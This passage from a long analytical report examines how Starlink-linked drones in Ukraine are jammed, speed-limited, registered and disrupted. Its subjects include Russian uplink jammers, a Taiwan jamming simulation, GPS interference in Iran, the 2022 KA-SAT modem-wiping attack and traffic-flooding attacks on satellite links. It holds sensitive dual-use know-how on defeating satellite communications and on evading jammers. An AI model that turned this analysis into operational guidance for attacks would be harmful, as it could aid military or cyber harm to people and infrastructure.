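Hunder also watched a failed mission in which a Ukrainian regiment's drone missed a fuel tanker and a Russian missile hit the surveillance drone following the truck. Militarnyi published a video frame from a Russian interceptor targeting a Ukrainian Hornet that carried a Starlink Mini. A satellite link keeps the pilot in contact but does not stop a missile or an interceptor. By July, Russia was also using a jammer called Volna Kupol Garant against Starlink. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports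 that SpaceX's speed restrictions were hampering the campaign in late November.

These strikes are good evidence that a small terminal can deliver usable video from low-flying drones far beyond the radio horizon. This should also hold for swarms, because a terminal works the same way whether or not the drone is coordinating with others. The strikes are much weaker evidence about the gateway design, in which one link that enemy fire can cut carries traffic for a whole group. They also provide little evidence about coordination, because pilots made the decisions that a swarm's software would have to share among the drones by radio.

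### What remains exposed

The terminal needs a view of the sky. Dense woods, a roof or a narrow street can block most of it, and heavy rain weakens signals at 11 to 14 GHz much more than at 2.4 GHz. A drone waiting on the ground under trees to avoid being seen from above may lose its link while it stays there.

The terminal also has to transmit, almost continuously if it sends video. Most of the power goes up in the narrow beam, but a phased array leaks some to the sides. If the beam has a gain of 2,000 and the leak is a thousandth as strong, a receiver on the ground gets about twice the signal it would get from a simple antenna with the same transmitter. Chuika, the detector described earlier, scans only up to 6 GHz, so it would miss the satellite uplink at 14 GHz. It might well pick up the Mini's Wi-Fi, if the crew left it on, or a gateway's mesh radio.

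Network capacity could become a problem for large swarms because drones mostly send data, while Starlink is designed to favour users who mostly receive it. SpaceX planned for each third-generation satellite to send users over 1,000 gigabits a second and receive over 200 from them, which it described as 24 times the uplink capacity of the second generation. A second-generation satellite can therefore receive about 8 gigabits a second, enough for some 1,600 video streams if it serves nobody else. By late 2025, Ukraine alone had around 200,000 terminals, according to Kuragina.

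The limit is tighter for drones that are close together. Stepanets puts the uplink band at 500 MHz, divided into eight channels of about 62.5 MHz. With a signal ten times stronger than the noise, one channel can carry at most 216 megabits a second, or 43 video streams. A hundred drones attacking the same town would need three channels for video, and would compete for them with every other Starlink user nearby. Their position messages would take up 0.2 megabits a second, about a thousandth of one channel.

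## How satellite links are jammed

Russia's newest satellite jammers attack the uplink channels, which also limit how much video a swarm can send. Starlink satellites transmit to terminals at 10.7 to 12.7 GHz, and terminals transmit to satellites at 14.0 to 14.5 GHz, according to Stepanets. A jamming crew can drown out the satellite's signal at the terminal (downlink jamming) or the terminal's signal at the satellite (uplink jamming), but needs different equipment for each because the bands are separate.

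Either uplink or downlink jamming can end a piloted attack. Uplink jamming near the target stops the drone's video, and downlink jamming stops the pilot's commands. If one direction fails, the other probably fails soon afterwards, because each end needs replies to keep the connection open. The pilot's terminal may be hundreds of kilometres away and unaffected.

### Jamming the terminal

A downlink jammer on the ground can be much closer to the terminal than the satellite is. At 5.5 km, it is 100 times closer than a satellite at 550 km, so if both send the same power towards the terminal, the interference arrives 10,000 times stronger than the satellite's signal. The terminal's narrow beam cancels most of the advantage of being closer. If the antenna is a thousand times less sensitive to the side than along its beam, the interference is only ten times stronger than the signal, and the two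 are equal when the jammer is about 17 km away.

Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at RUSI, gives a much shorter range. He told Stephens (2026), in *Is Starlink still the un-jammable panacea many had thought?*, that a jammer would have to be around 20 m from the terminal. That seems too short for a strong jammer with a clear path, but a jammer on the ground seldom has one, because hills and trees get in the way and a drone's airframe partly shields a terminal mounted on top. The crew also has to know where the drone is, or else spread the jammer's power in all directions. The directions from which the terminal picks up the most interference also change whenever it turns its beam to another satellite. According to Stepanets, Russia's attempts to jam terminals in 2022 and 2023 had only minor, local effects, which supports Withington's general point that a jammer has to be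 close but doesn't confirm the 20 m figure.

### The Taiwan simulation

Hills and trees don't block a jammer high above the terminal, and it can get much closer to the terminal's beam. Researchers at Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology simulated 12 hours of this kind of jamming over an area the size of Taiwan, about 36,000 km². They estimated that China would need at least 935 powerful airborne jammers or about 2,000 weaker ones, according to Inside GNSS's *Can Russia’s Guarantor Jamming System Defeat the Starlink Mega-constellation?* (2026). The jammers would fly at about 18 km and aim narrow beams at the terminals, and each would cover about 39 km², according to The Maritime Executive's *Study* (2025).

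The plan has almost no reserve. Multiplying 935 aircraft by 39 km² gives 36,500 km², barely more than the area to be covered, so each loss would open a gap. If each aircraft could spend two-thirds of its time on station and the rest refuelling or under repair, China would need about 1,400. Covering the Taiwan Strait as well would take more. The plan also assumes control of the air, since aircraft at an altitude of 18 km are in view of radars hundreds of kilometres away. Withington called it a "Herculean task". The work is a simulation, so it shows that jamming downlinks over a wide area is possible in principle, but not that anyone could do it against an opponent who shoots at the aircraft.

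### Jamming the satellite

In uplink jamming, a terminal and a jammer a few kilometres apart are almost equally far from the satellite, so the relative strength of their signals there depends on how much power each sends towards it. Suppose a Starlink Mini transmits 2 W and its antenna makes the signal 2,000 times stronger along the beam. The signal from a 100 W jammer with a 1 m dish, which strengthens it about 13,000 times, would be more than 300 times stronger at the satellite. The jammer's crew needs to know which satellite is serving the drone, but not where the drone is.

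To affect a satellite, a ground jammer only has to be stronger than the terminal. A Starlink Mini terminal draws at most 40 W, and its video reaches the satellite. But Withington doubts in The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026) that a ground jammer can affect a satellite at all, because he thinks the signal would have to be extremely powerful to get there.

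Anton Zemlianyi, a Ukrainian security analyst, sees no solid basis for claims that Russian jammers affect the satellites themselves, but he accepts that interference may keep a satellite from receiving a terminal's signal. Both can be true because noise can block reception without damaging the receiver, which works again once the noise stops. *Russia begins mass production of Volna Kupol Garant EW system*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, cites an unnamed defence industry source who says that the jamming makes a satellite's onboard systems fail, but who offers no evidence.

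The satellites are hard to aim at because they move. At 14 GHz, the beam of a 1 m dish is only about 1.5 degrees wide, so the dish needs a fast, precise motor to track a satellite. Orbits are public, but they don't show which satellite is serving a particular drone, and Starlink can switch satellites every 15 seconds.

A satellite's narrow beams also limit the damage. Its antenna can reduce its sensitivity in the jammer's direction, unless the terminal is in almost the same direction. In *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming*, Jia, Ying and colleagues (2026) simulated one satellite 550 km above a user surrounded by four dish jammers. When the jammers were far from the user, the satellite could block them with little loss of data rate. When they were within about 5 km, the link became practically unusable. Seen from orbit, 5 km is only half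 a degree, too little for the satellite to block the jammers without also losing the user. This may be why a jammer with far more power than a terminal still affects only a small area.

### Volna Kupol Garant

Russia's main uplink jammer is Volna Kupol Garant, or "Wave Dome Guarantor". Nearly all the published numbers about it come from Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence ministry. He says the system points eight dishes at one satellite, with one dish for each of Starlink's eight uplink channels. TASS's source also describes a narrow signal that blinds the satellites' receiving antennas. The two sources are on opposite sides, so their agreement on the basic method is fairly good evidence for it.

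The number of dishes is less certain. Beskrestnov describes six trailers with room for two dishes each. Defence Blog's *Ukraine hunts down Russian jammers targeting Starlink satellites* (2026) takes this to mean 12 dishes, while Inside GNSS assumes that some trailers carry only one. If there are 12, four could be spares or could turn early towards the next satellite.

Beskrestnov says that Ukrainian forces first recorded Russian jamming of Starlink near Kharkiv in 2024 and quickly destroyed the system responsible. Mass use began in 2026, after Ukrainian drones started hitting supply lines far behind the front. He told Hunder that Ukraine had detected about ten systems by July. He estimated that each could destabilise Starlink over about 20 km² and that the maker, a company in occupied Crimea, charged the Russian army $1.5 million per system.

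An area of 20 km² is a circle with a radius of about 2.5 km. Lining a 300 km road with such circles edge to edge would take 60 systems and cost $90 million. However, neighbouring circles would touch only at the road, leaving gaps on either side through which a drone could approach with its link intact. Protecting a strip 2 km wide on each side would take 98 systems. УНН's *росія готує ще 300–400 комплексів РЕБ проти Starlink* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov has since put the area at between 15 and 25 km², which changes the cost considerably.

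| Area per system | Radius | Systems for 300 km, edge to edge | Systems for 300 km, 2 km each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km² | 2.2 km | 69 ($104 million) | 171 ($257 million) |
| 20 km² | 2.5 km | 60 ($90 million) | 98 ($147 million) |
| 25 km² | 2.8 km | 54 ($81 million) | 76 ($114 million) |

Withington considers the system far too expensive for such a small area and says a drone can fly around it. He is right that covering whole regions would cost too much. Russia occupies about a fifth of Ukraine, or some 120,000 km², which would need 6,000 systems costing $9 billion in total. But Russia has much less to cover if it protects only depots, bridges and the busiest roads, and a drone can't avoid the jamming by flying around it if its target is inside the jammed area.

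### Crossing the last 2.5 kilometres

A drone at 100 km/h takes about 90 seconds to fly 2.5 km. A fuel truck at 60 km/h travels 1.5 km in that time, so a drone that loses its pilot at the edge of the circle will probably miss it. A depot doesn't move, so the drone can still reach it by flying to its coordinates.

Target lock can extend this to moving targets if the drone locks on before it enters the circle. According to Inside GNSS, a Ukrainian video of a strike on one of the jammers may show this. But the cheap 90-degree camera described earlier could not lock on from 2.5 km, so many inexpensive drones would still need a pilot inside the circle.

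A swarm can also keep its gateway drone 3 km from the target, outside the jammed area, and use the mesh to keep the attack drones connected. Interference at 14 GHz does not affect a mesh on much lower frequencies. An ordinary jammer next to the target might disrupt the mesh, so the defenders would need both kinds of jammer.

### Strikes on the jammers

Jammers that protect a target also become targets. By July, Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment had taken part in attacks on two of them, one of which was hit several hours after it was detected. A crew commander told Hunder that Starlink drones flew without problems as soon as the jammer was hit. This is one crew's account, but it suggests the jamming was real. Ukrainian soldiers also told the Spanish newspaper El Mundo that such systems make Starlink less effective, according to The Insider.

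Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the US research organisation CNA, calls the jammer a "powerful beacon" because its signal helps an enemy find it. But the dishes point upwards, so a receiver on the ground picks up only the small part of the signal that leaks to the side. Chuika, the detector that misses the terminals' uplink, would miss this signal too. The row of six trailers with egg-shaped covers may have revealed the jammers more often than their signals did.

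Russia has started to hide the dishes better. In 24 Канал's *Прикривають площу у 25 квадратів* (2026), Beskrestnov said on 2 November that crews now put them in a few trucks among dozens at a lorry park, or one at a time in small car trailers spread over the surrounding ground. Polycarbonate canopies and greenhouses can also cover the equipment. The dishes are about a metre across and need a clear view straight up, which limits how well crews can conceal them. Beskrestnov says in Кметик's *Росіяни знайшли спосіб глушити Starlink на великих територіях* (2026) that the system can run on generators and doesn't have to stand near an electrical substation, so looking for power lines will not find every one.

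Ukraine still finds some satellite jamming stations. Its General Staff reported hitting one near Sartana, in occupied Donetsk region, on the night of 8 November, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strikes Russian satellite communications jamming station, General Staff says* (2026).

### Several satellites overhead

Eight dishes covering eight channels can block one satellite, but a terminal in Ukraine has 20 to 60 satellites in view. Inside GNSS asks why the terminal doesn't switch to another satellite, and whether something keeps pointing the dishes at the next relevant one. Beskrestnov's description and the Russian claims contain no answer.

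The jammer is unlikely to block several satellites by accident. Its beam covers about a five-thousandth of the terminal's field of view, so it would seldom hit two at once. Outside the beam, the dish doesn't boost the jamming signal, so in the earlier example the interference at any other satellite would be about a fortieth as strong as the terminal's signal.

The crew could instead follow the satellite serving the area, if they can identify it from its downlink signal. When service moves to another satellite, the dishes have to turn. A dish that turns 10 degrees a second would need up to 11 seconds to cross a 110-degree field of view, and Starlink may switch again only a few seconds later. The link would work in short bursts, which would fit Beskrestnov's claim that the system destabilises Starlink connections. A pilot who sees the target only every few seconds could still miss it.

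Starlink may also be slow to react to uplink jamming. In the American road test, a terminal switched satellites soon after a bridge blocked its view. When only the uplink is jammed, the terminal still receives the satellite's signal clearly, so it may not switch. The network has to detect that the terminal's own signal is missing and assign another satellite. SpaceX does not publish how quickly the network can do this, and could presumably change the speed with a software update.

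### Using several satellites against a jammer

Jia and colleagues simulated what happens when several satellites receive a terminal's signal together. Using real Starlink orbits, they placed the terminal near Boulder, Colorado, and a jammer with 100 times its power 1 km away. The jammer's dish always pointed at the nearest satellite. With only that satellite receiving, the terminal could send almost nothing. With three satellites, it could send more than 7.5 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth in over half of the 400 simulated moments, and with five, up to 11. On one 62.5 MHz Starlink channel, 7.5 bits per second per hertz would be about 470 megabits per second, enough for more than 90 video streams.

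Most of this gain comes from the terminal sending its data through other satellites when the jammer blocks one. If Volna Kupol Garant also jams one satellite at a time, Starlink could recover much of the lost service by switching quickly to another satellite, without any new way of combining signals.

Joint reception matters more when the jammer can attack several satellites at once. Jia and colleagues also simulated a jammer that had a phased array and information about how the terminal was dividing its signal. At a distance of 7 km and with five satellites, the terminal still achieved at least 1 bit per hertz about three-quarters of the time. That is about 62 megabits a second on one Starlink channel, enough for 12 video streams. Joint reception helps because the satellites are in different directions, so together they can separate two transmitters that would be almost indistinguishable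 to a single satellite.

The simulation makes several generous assumptions. Its terminal transmits 100 W, more than twice what a Mini draws in total, and can send to several satellites at once. The satellites also have data on how the jammer's signal reaches them, and their clocks are synchronized closely enough to combine what they receive. Each simulated satellite has 36 antenna elements and receives a channel 100 MHz wide. At 8 bits per measurement, sharing the raw signals would take about 58 gigabits a second per satellite, more than a quarter of what Starlink's lasers can carry. Satellites could reduce the data before sending it, but the method looks more practical for a few jammed areas than for the whole network.

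### Satellite navigation and the disruption in Iran

A crew can also disturb a Starlink terminal by jamming satellite navigation signals, without transmitting on any Starlink frequency. The terminal normally uses these signals to aim its beam and to get the precise time it needs to exchange data with the satellite. They are faint and much easier to jam than Starlink's own signals.

A small position error doesn't make the beam miss the satellite. The Mini's beam is about 4 degrees wide, so with a satellite overhead, a false position has to be about 19 km off before the satellite reaches the edge of the beam. A drone at 100 km/h that kept using its last correct position would take over 11 minutes to fly that far. Timing is more sensitive to error. A terminal that misjudges its distance to the satellite by 3 km transmits 10 millionths of a second too early or too late. While the link works,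 the terminal can probably correct its clock from the satellite's signals. The error therefore matters most after an interruption, when the terminal has to find a satellite again. Drones that bank and dive have many interruptions.

In January 2026, Iran's government shut down the internet during protests, and protesters turned to Starlink. The government then disabled Starlink for periods in parts of the country. Withington told Stephens that the government seems to have done this by jamming GPS where it believed there were terminals. Lawfare describes false GPS signals instead. A rooftop terminal whose GPS is jammed could keep using its last known position, but false signals can make it aim at the wrong part of the sky. The government may have used both methods.

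Stephens gives no measurements of how much data got through or how many terminals failed. The case is therefore good evidence that interference with satellite navigation can interrupt Starlink in many places, but weak evidence that it can cut off a whole country. The terminals were also civilian. Withington says military equipment would have other sources of position and time that are much harder to jam, and Stepanets describes the problem as a weakness of unmodified terminals.

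Jamming satellite navigation also harms the side that does it. Iran's security forces probably needed GPS themselves. Russia risked disrupting its own Starlink terminals until it lost access to the service in February 2026. Most of its Geran drones still navigate by satellite, so jamming along their routes would send some off course.

Analysts told Stephens that China could disrupt OneWeb, one of Taiwan's two backup satellite networks, by jamming GPS on a large scale around the island. Ships could start the jamming, but sustaining it would probably require a permanent station on land. Jamming GPS this way would be far easier than keeping 935 aircraft in the air. The other backup network, run by SES, does not depend on GPS.

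### How far the denial reaches

TASS's source says several Volna Kupol Garant systems can shut down Starlink in an entire region, and dozens could temporarily disrupt the whole network. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, considers such claims exaggerated. It thinks TASS probably wants to signal to Russians and the West that the system can protect sites deep inside Russia, according to Радіо Свобода's *ISW прокоментував заяви Росії щодо власної системи РЕБ для протидії Starlink*.

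The number of jammers is still growing. Beskrestnov said in September that Russian companies were buying parts for another 300 to 400 systems. If each covers 20 km², together they would cover 6,000 to 8,000 km², or about 5 to 7% of the occupied territory. They would cost $450 million to $600 million. Placed in a line with their coverage areas touching, they would cover 1,500 to 2,000 km of road. He said that by November Russia had covered nearly all critical sites in occupied Crimea and was placing more systems along the front.

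In combat so far, Starlink has been blocked only locally, by expensive jammers that Ukrainian drones can find and destroy. The only evidence that jamming Starlink's own frequencies could block it over a wide area comes from the Taiwan simulation and Russian claims. Interference with satellite navigation affects a larger area, but it works best against unmodified terminals. A few hundred well-hidden jammers would still matter a great deal, because Russia would put them around the targets Ukraine most wants to hit. A drone attacking one of those targets would have to fly the last minute and a half without its pilot.

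## Who can switch the network off, and what else can stop it

A jammer has to overpower a satellite link near each target, but the network's operator can end service over a whole country from a control room. A terminal must identify itself before a satellite will carry its data, and the network can accept or refuse it. SpaceX does not publish its exact method, but an operator can sort terminals by account, place or speed:

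- Each terminal has its own identity number and cryptographic keys. The network looks up the number in a register and refuses any terminal that is missing from it.
- The network needs a terminal's rough position to aim a satellite's beam at it. It can compare that position with a map and refuse service inside a country or a smaller area.
- Two positions a few seconds apart give a speed. A drone at 100 km/h moves 417 m in 15 seconds, so an error of 10 m changes the result by only about 2 km/h.

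An account check cuts off friendly terminals that are not yet registered and lets the enemy use captured ones. Restricting coverage by map works badly near a moving front line, where both armies may use terminals a few kilometres apart. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson region, during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

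A speed limit can be applied without a list or a front line, but it affects Russian and Ukrainian drones alike. It also applies to speed over the ground, which depends on the wind. A drone flying at 100 km/h into a 30 km/h headwind would move at 70 km/h and stay under a limit of 75 km/h. With the same wind behind it, the drone would move at 130 km/h and exceed the limit.

By the earlier estimate, covering all of occupied Ukraine with Russia's satellite jammers would take about 6,000 systems and $9 billion. A speed limit covers the same area for almost nothing and needs no equipment near the front that drones could attack.

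### The speed limit and the register of early 2026

SpaceX first limited terminals by speed in Ukraine to stop Russian drones. In late 2025, the Russian unit Rubikon began using live video to attack moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, the main Ukrainian supply route in western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Ukraine asked SpaceX for help in late January, after finding Starlink on a Russian drone over Ukrainian territory.

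The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* cites a Ukrainian report that the preliminary speed limit on Starlink terminals was about 75 km/h. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* gives a range of 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the winged drones that Russia was using. The limit did not affect terminals in Russian trenches and command posts, which don't move.

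Those terminals lost service in early February, when Ukraine's defence ministry and SpaceX introduced a register of approved terminals. Civilians registered at local government offices, businesses registered online, and military units used a separate secure channel. SpaceX disconnected every terminal in Ukraine that was not on the list. Officials spoke of more than 50,000 terminals, and Kuragina estimates four times as many.

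Some Ukrainian military terminals also went offline because their units had not registered them, a soldier told Politico. The ministry updated the list once a day at first, so a unit that replaced a destroyed terminal in the morning might have had to wait until the next day for a connection.

The defence ministry said that even approved terminals worked only when stationary or moving slowly. This limit would have grounded Ukraine's Starlink drones, but Meduza reports that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service. The exemption preserved Ukraine's strikes behind the front but left all its fast Starlink drones dependent on a setting that Ukraine did not control.

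### What Russia lost in February

Both sides said the register had badly disrupted Russian communications. A Moscow politician who also works in state broadcasting wrote of a "hellish mess", and Russian soldiers appealed for donations to buy radio equipment, TWZ reported. These complaints are fairly good evidence because they embarrassed the Russian side. On the Ukrainian side, Serhii Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser, said Russian assaults had stopped in many areas, and the partisan group Atesh claimed that Russian troops without communications had killed 12 of their own men. TWZ could not verify the Atesh claim.

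These reports show that unregistered terminals stopped working and that Russian units had no equally good replacement ready. None of them includes a measurement of the effect, such as how many terminals lost service or how long orders took to arrive, so they don't establish how much Russia's fighting ability fell or for how long.

Claims about territory are weaker still. In mid-February, the news agency AFP calculated from the Institute for the Study of War's maps that Ukraine had retaken about 200 km² in five days. The institute thought Ukrainian troops were probably exploiting the loss of Starlink, but that explanation is an inference. In the same weeks, Russia was also slowing down Telegram, which its soldiers used to coordinate, and Ukraine chose where to attack. A comparison between sectors where Russian units had relied heavily on Starlink and sectors where they had not would be better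 evidence, but nobody has published one.

Russian units fell back on the ground radio bridges and mesh networks described earlier. Russian bloggers quoted by TWZ said Gazprom's satellite service also worked, but more slowly, and mentioned Chinese satellites and ways around the register as longer-term options. One way around the register is to have a Ukrainian register the terminal, and Ukrainian officials said Russians were pressing the families of prisoners of war to do this. There is good reason to keep both the account check and the speed limit, because a terminal registered under a false user would pass the check, but the speed limit would still make it useless on most attack drones.

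### The October restriction and its return

In October 2026, Ukraine's own fast drones lost their satellite links. The limits changed several times over the next seven weeks:

- In the night before 14 October, terminals on fast-moving drones began to lose service without warning. Beskrestnov said that the "military package" now worked only up to 100 mph, or 161 km/h, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).
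- On 15 October, the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h before rising again a day later, by Meduza's account. But a person in Ukraine's defence ministry said that same day that terminals worked at up to 160 km/h, according to a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026).
- On 17 October, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that interceptor drones still lost their link above 161 km/h, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*.
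- On 24 October, the defence ministry recorded stable connections at over 400 km/h, according to Ravid (2026) in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*.
- On 12 November, Zelensky reported several days of new disruptions. A day later he said that speed limits applied along the entire front line and in occupied territory, according to The Straits Times' *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (2026).
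- On 27 November, a senior member of the Ukrainian military told Myronyshena that the limits existed only over occupied territory.

The disagreement about 15 October may come from different limits on different terminals. Politico Europe, cited by Stanciuc, found that terminals dropped out at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. Accounts of how long the cut lasted also differ. Yevhen Karas, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said it "lasted only one day", according to Associated Press' *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026). He added that his regiment lost drones and some missions failed. Officials quoted in Blann and Morton's *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) describe more than a week of disruption.

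### How a speed limit affects an attack

A drone pilot in Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps lost the connection for 10 to 20 seconds while flying at 110 to 120 km/h, according to the Financial Times. In that time a drone travels 300 to 670 m without pilot control, which may be the whole final approach to a moving truck.

Flying more slowly keeps the link but gives air defences more time to shoot the drones down. Some of Ukraine's most used drones could fly at only half their previous speed, according to Cook (2026) in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*. If defences shoot down 20% of drones at full speed and the risk per minute stays the same, halving the speed would double the flight time and raise losses to 36%. Myronyshena's sources reported extremely high losses on some missions over occupied territory in November and said others were cancelled, but gave no numbers.

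Interceptor drones are affected more. The jet-powered Russian drones fly at about 400 km/h, so an interceptor held to 160 km/h cannot catch one from behind. It can meet a drone coming towards it, but only if it starts within about 24 degrees of the target's path, as seen from the target. At a point 10 km ahead of the target, that means starting within roughly 4.4 km of the path on either side. An interceptor faster than its target could in principle approach from any direction, if it had enough battery.

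Zelensky says that jet-powered drones are getting through to electrical substations because of the speed limit. The geometry supports his claim, but it is hard to judge how much the limit matters because the attacks grew at the same time. Cook reports that Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August. With that increase, more drones would have reached their targets even if every interceptor had kept its link.

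The October restriction also provides some of the first combat evidence on the gateway design. A Ukrainian commander told Politico that his unit's Hornet drones had carried out strikes over a mesh network, with a single Starlink-equipped drone relaying the traffic. This let them reach targets behind Russian electronic warfare until the restriction stopped the strikes.

A gateway could stay under a 160 km/h limit by circling slowly while the attack drones fly ahead, connected to it through the mesh. With a 72 km/h limit, many winged drones could not stay in the air, leaving only a hovering gateway. Without a gateway, the attack drones can still exchange positions and divide up targets, but the operators lose sight of all of them at once.

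### Who gave the order

Speaking anonymously, two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to slow Ukraine's Starshield service came from inside the White House. Pentagon leaders had received the message, but the officials did not say who had made the decision. A senior Ukrainian official, also anonymous, separately told Reuters that Washington had told Kyiv it was a White House decision.

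A senior US official replied, "No such request was ever made by the president." This denial covers only the president, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked about other officials. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that the White House separately called the disruption a "technical malfunction". Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decides any limits. PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) describes a "blame game" among officials and their allies.

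Washington had a motive, because Donald Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. He blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November elections, and US officials had told Kyiv he wanted them to stop when the two sides met in Miami on 9 October. But this doesn't establish who gave an order, and the timing could be a coincidence.

The pattern of the failure is better evidence, because it largely rules out a hardware fault. Zelensky said Ukraine sent vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries, where the terminals worked normally at speed. A fault in a satellite or terminal would not stop at a border or begin at exactly 100 mph.

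A deliberate decision is the most likely explanation for the speed limit, though the evidence doesn't identify who made it. Officials' accounts support this, and an accident is harder to believe after the limit disappeared in October and returned in November in a smaller area. A mistake in the settings is still possible. Kyiv was discussing whether to buy a more expensive "aircraft package", according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Starshield Speed Limit Disrupted Drone Missions* (2026). If that is right, the limit is probably an ordinary feature of SpaceX's service plans, and someone could apply it to Ukraine's terminals by changing their plan, deliberately or by accident.

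Musk has also explained the limits differently, accusing Kyiv of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks and saying that SpaceX had closed this "loophole", Cook reports. The dispute is therefore partly about which service the drones were using. According to Musk, the limits were up to the US government if the drones were on Starshield. SpaceX could have acted alone if they were on commercial Starlink.

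Published reports conflict on which satellite service Ukraine's defensive drones use. Ravid writes that Ukraine uses Starlink for defensive drones and Starshield for attacks, while Cook writes that interceptors use Starshield too. Since both services run on the same satellites, a drone's crew may not notice any difference until one service stops.

### No settled explanation by December

Ukraine still had no agreed explanation in early December. Denys Sienik, its senior diplomat in Washington, said he had asked the Pentagon, the White House and SpaceX, but "Nobody provided answers" (The Straits Times, *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*, 2026). Zelensky said that SpaceX had denied in November that any restrictions were in place and had blamed a technical issue. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that NATO could not tell either,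 and that Musk says he restricted only Starlink.

On 2 December, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Starshield was not yet working in Ukraine because the contracts were not final, according to Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026). He said Starlink was operating normally under a separate commercial contract. His statement about Starshield is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian ministry's October measurements of "Starlink/Starshield" speeds, or with Sienik's statement that an existing Starshield contract runs until mid-2027. Rubio may have meant a new contract. If he meant the current service, the drones that lost their links were never on Starshield, and Musk's account becomes more plausible.

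Thom Tillis, a Republican US senator, announced an inquiry into the Pentagon's role, and a group of Democrats wrote to Musk seeking more information. Until one of these inquiries produces documents, Ukrainian planners have to assume that the limit can change overnight. Even if Congress identifies the person responsible, that will not give Ukraine control of the setting.

### Outages and overloaded channels

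Starlink can also fail by accident. On 24 July 2025, it went down around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core of the network. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said at the time that Starlink was down along the entire front.

Another outage in August 2025 cut contact with about two dozen US Navy drone boats for almost an hour, according to Navy documents that Reuters described. If Musk is right, the United States controls Starshield's settings, but that control didn't help when the underlying network failed.

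A network that fails for one hour a year still works 99.99% of the time, but every drone loses its link during that same hour. The Ptashka-17 attack drone from an earlier example flies for at least 50 minutes, so an hour-long outage could outlast its whole flight.

A Navy report from April 2025 found a different problem in tests with several uncrewed vehicles, where reliance on Starlink had shown limits "under multiple-vehicle load". Reuters does not seem to have had figures for the load or the lost data, but a rough calculation shows how the link could be overloaded. An uncrewed boat needs cameras on all sides. If 24 boats each sent four video streams of 5 megabits a second, they would produce 480 megabits a second. One Starlink uplink channel carries at most about 216 under good conditions, so the group would need three channels to itself.

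These trials are the best public evidence on groups of uncrewed vehicles that share a satellite network. At sea there are no hills or trees to block the sky, and no enemy was jamming, so the failures came from the equipment or the network. But the April report also faulted equipment from other suppliers, and it is unclear how much of the trouble came from Starlink. The trials are therefore a reason to test vehicles as a group, but they can't be used to estimate how many drones Starlink can serve.

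Two software changes on the vehicles can relieve the overload, though neither helps in an outage. If each boat sent one stream instead of four and switched cameras on request, the same group would need 120 megabits. A swarm that divided its own work would need even less, because its operators would not have to watch every vehicle.

### The KA-SAT attack of 2022

An attacker can use the operator's own controls. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connection to KA-SAT, a geostationary satellite owned by the American company Viasat. By Viasat's account, published that March, the attack worked roughly as follows:

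1. The attackers entered through a badly configured remote-access device.
2. They moved from there to the part of the network that manages customers' modems.
3. They sent a large number of modems valid management commands, which overwrote data in their memory.

The modems could no longer join the network, although the attackers had not damaged the satellite or jammed any signals. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring, although Germany was probably not the target. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May 2022.

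The military effect is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later said the army mainly used land lines and kept satellite links as a backup. If so, the damage was limited because Ukraine relied on satellites less than it does now.

The attack is relevant to drones because a network needs a way to change settings on all its terminals. The operator uses it for legitimate restrictions and software updates, and an intruder who can pass as the operator could use it too. Restarting a terminal fixes many faults but does not restore a wiped memory, and a drone in flight has nobody aboard to replace the modem. Starlink is a different system and may be much better protected. It has kept working through more than four years of war, although Russia has strong reasons to attack it.

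### Flooding the network with traffic

The KA-SAT attack began when several modems inside Ukraine sent so much useless data that many others could not stay online. An attacker needs no jammer for this, because the traffic comes from terminals that the network accepts.

*ICARUS* (Giuliari, Ciussani and colleagues, 2021), a simulation study, shows how an attacker might overload a link in a low-orbit satellite constellation. Orbits are public, so the attacker can calculate which satellite links will carry data between two places at a given moment. The attacker then makes many hijacked computers exchange data along routes that share one link. Each computer sends little enough to look normal, but together they fill the link and block other users' data.

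Starlink's uplink would be much easier to fill than its laser links. If each terminal can upload 20 megabits a second, 11 terminals could fill one channel of 216 megabits a second, and about 400 could use up the 8 gigabits a second that a second-generation satellite can receive. It would take 10,000 terminals to fill the 200 gigabits a second that the lasers can carry.

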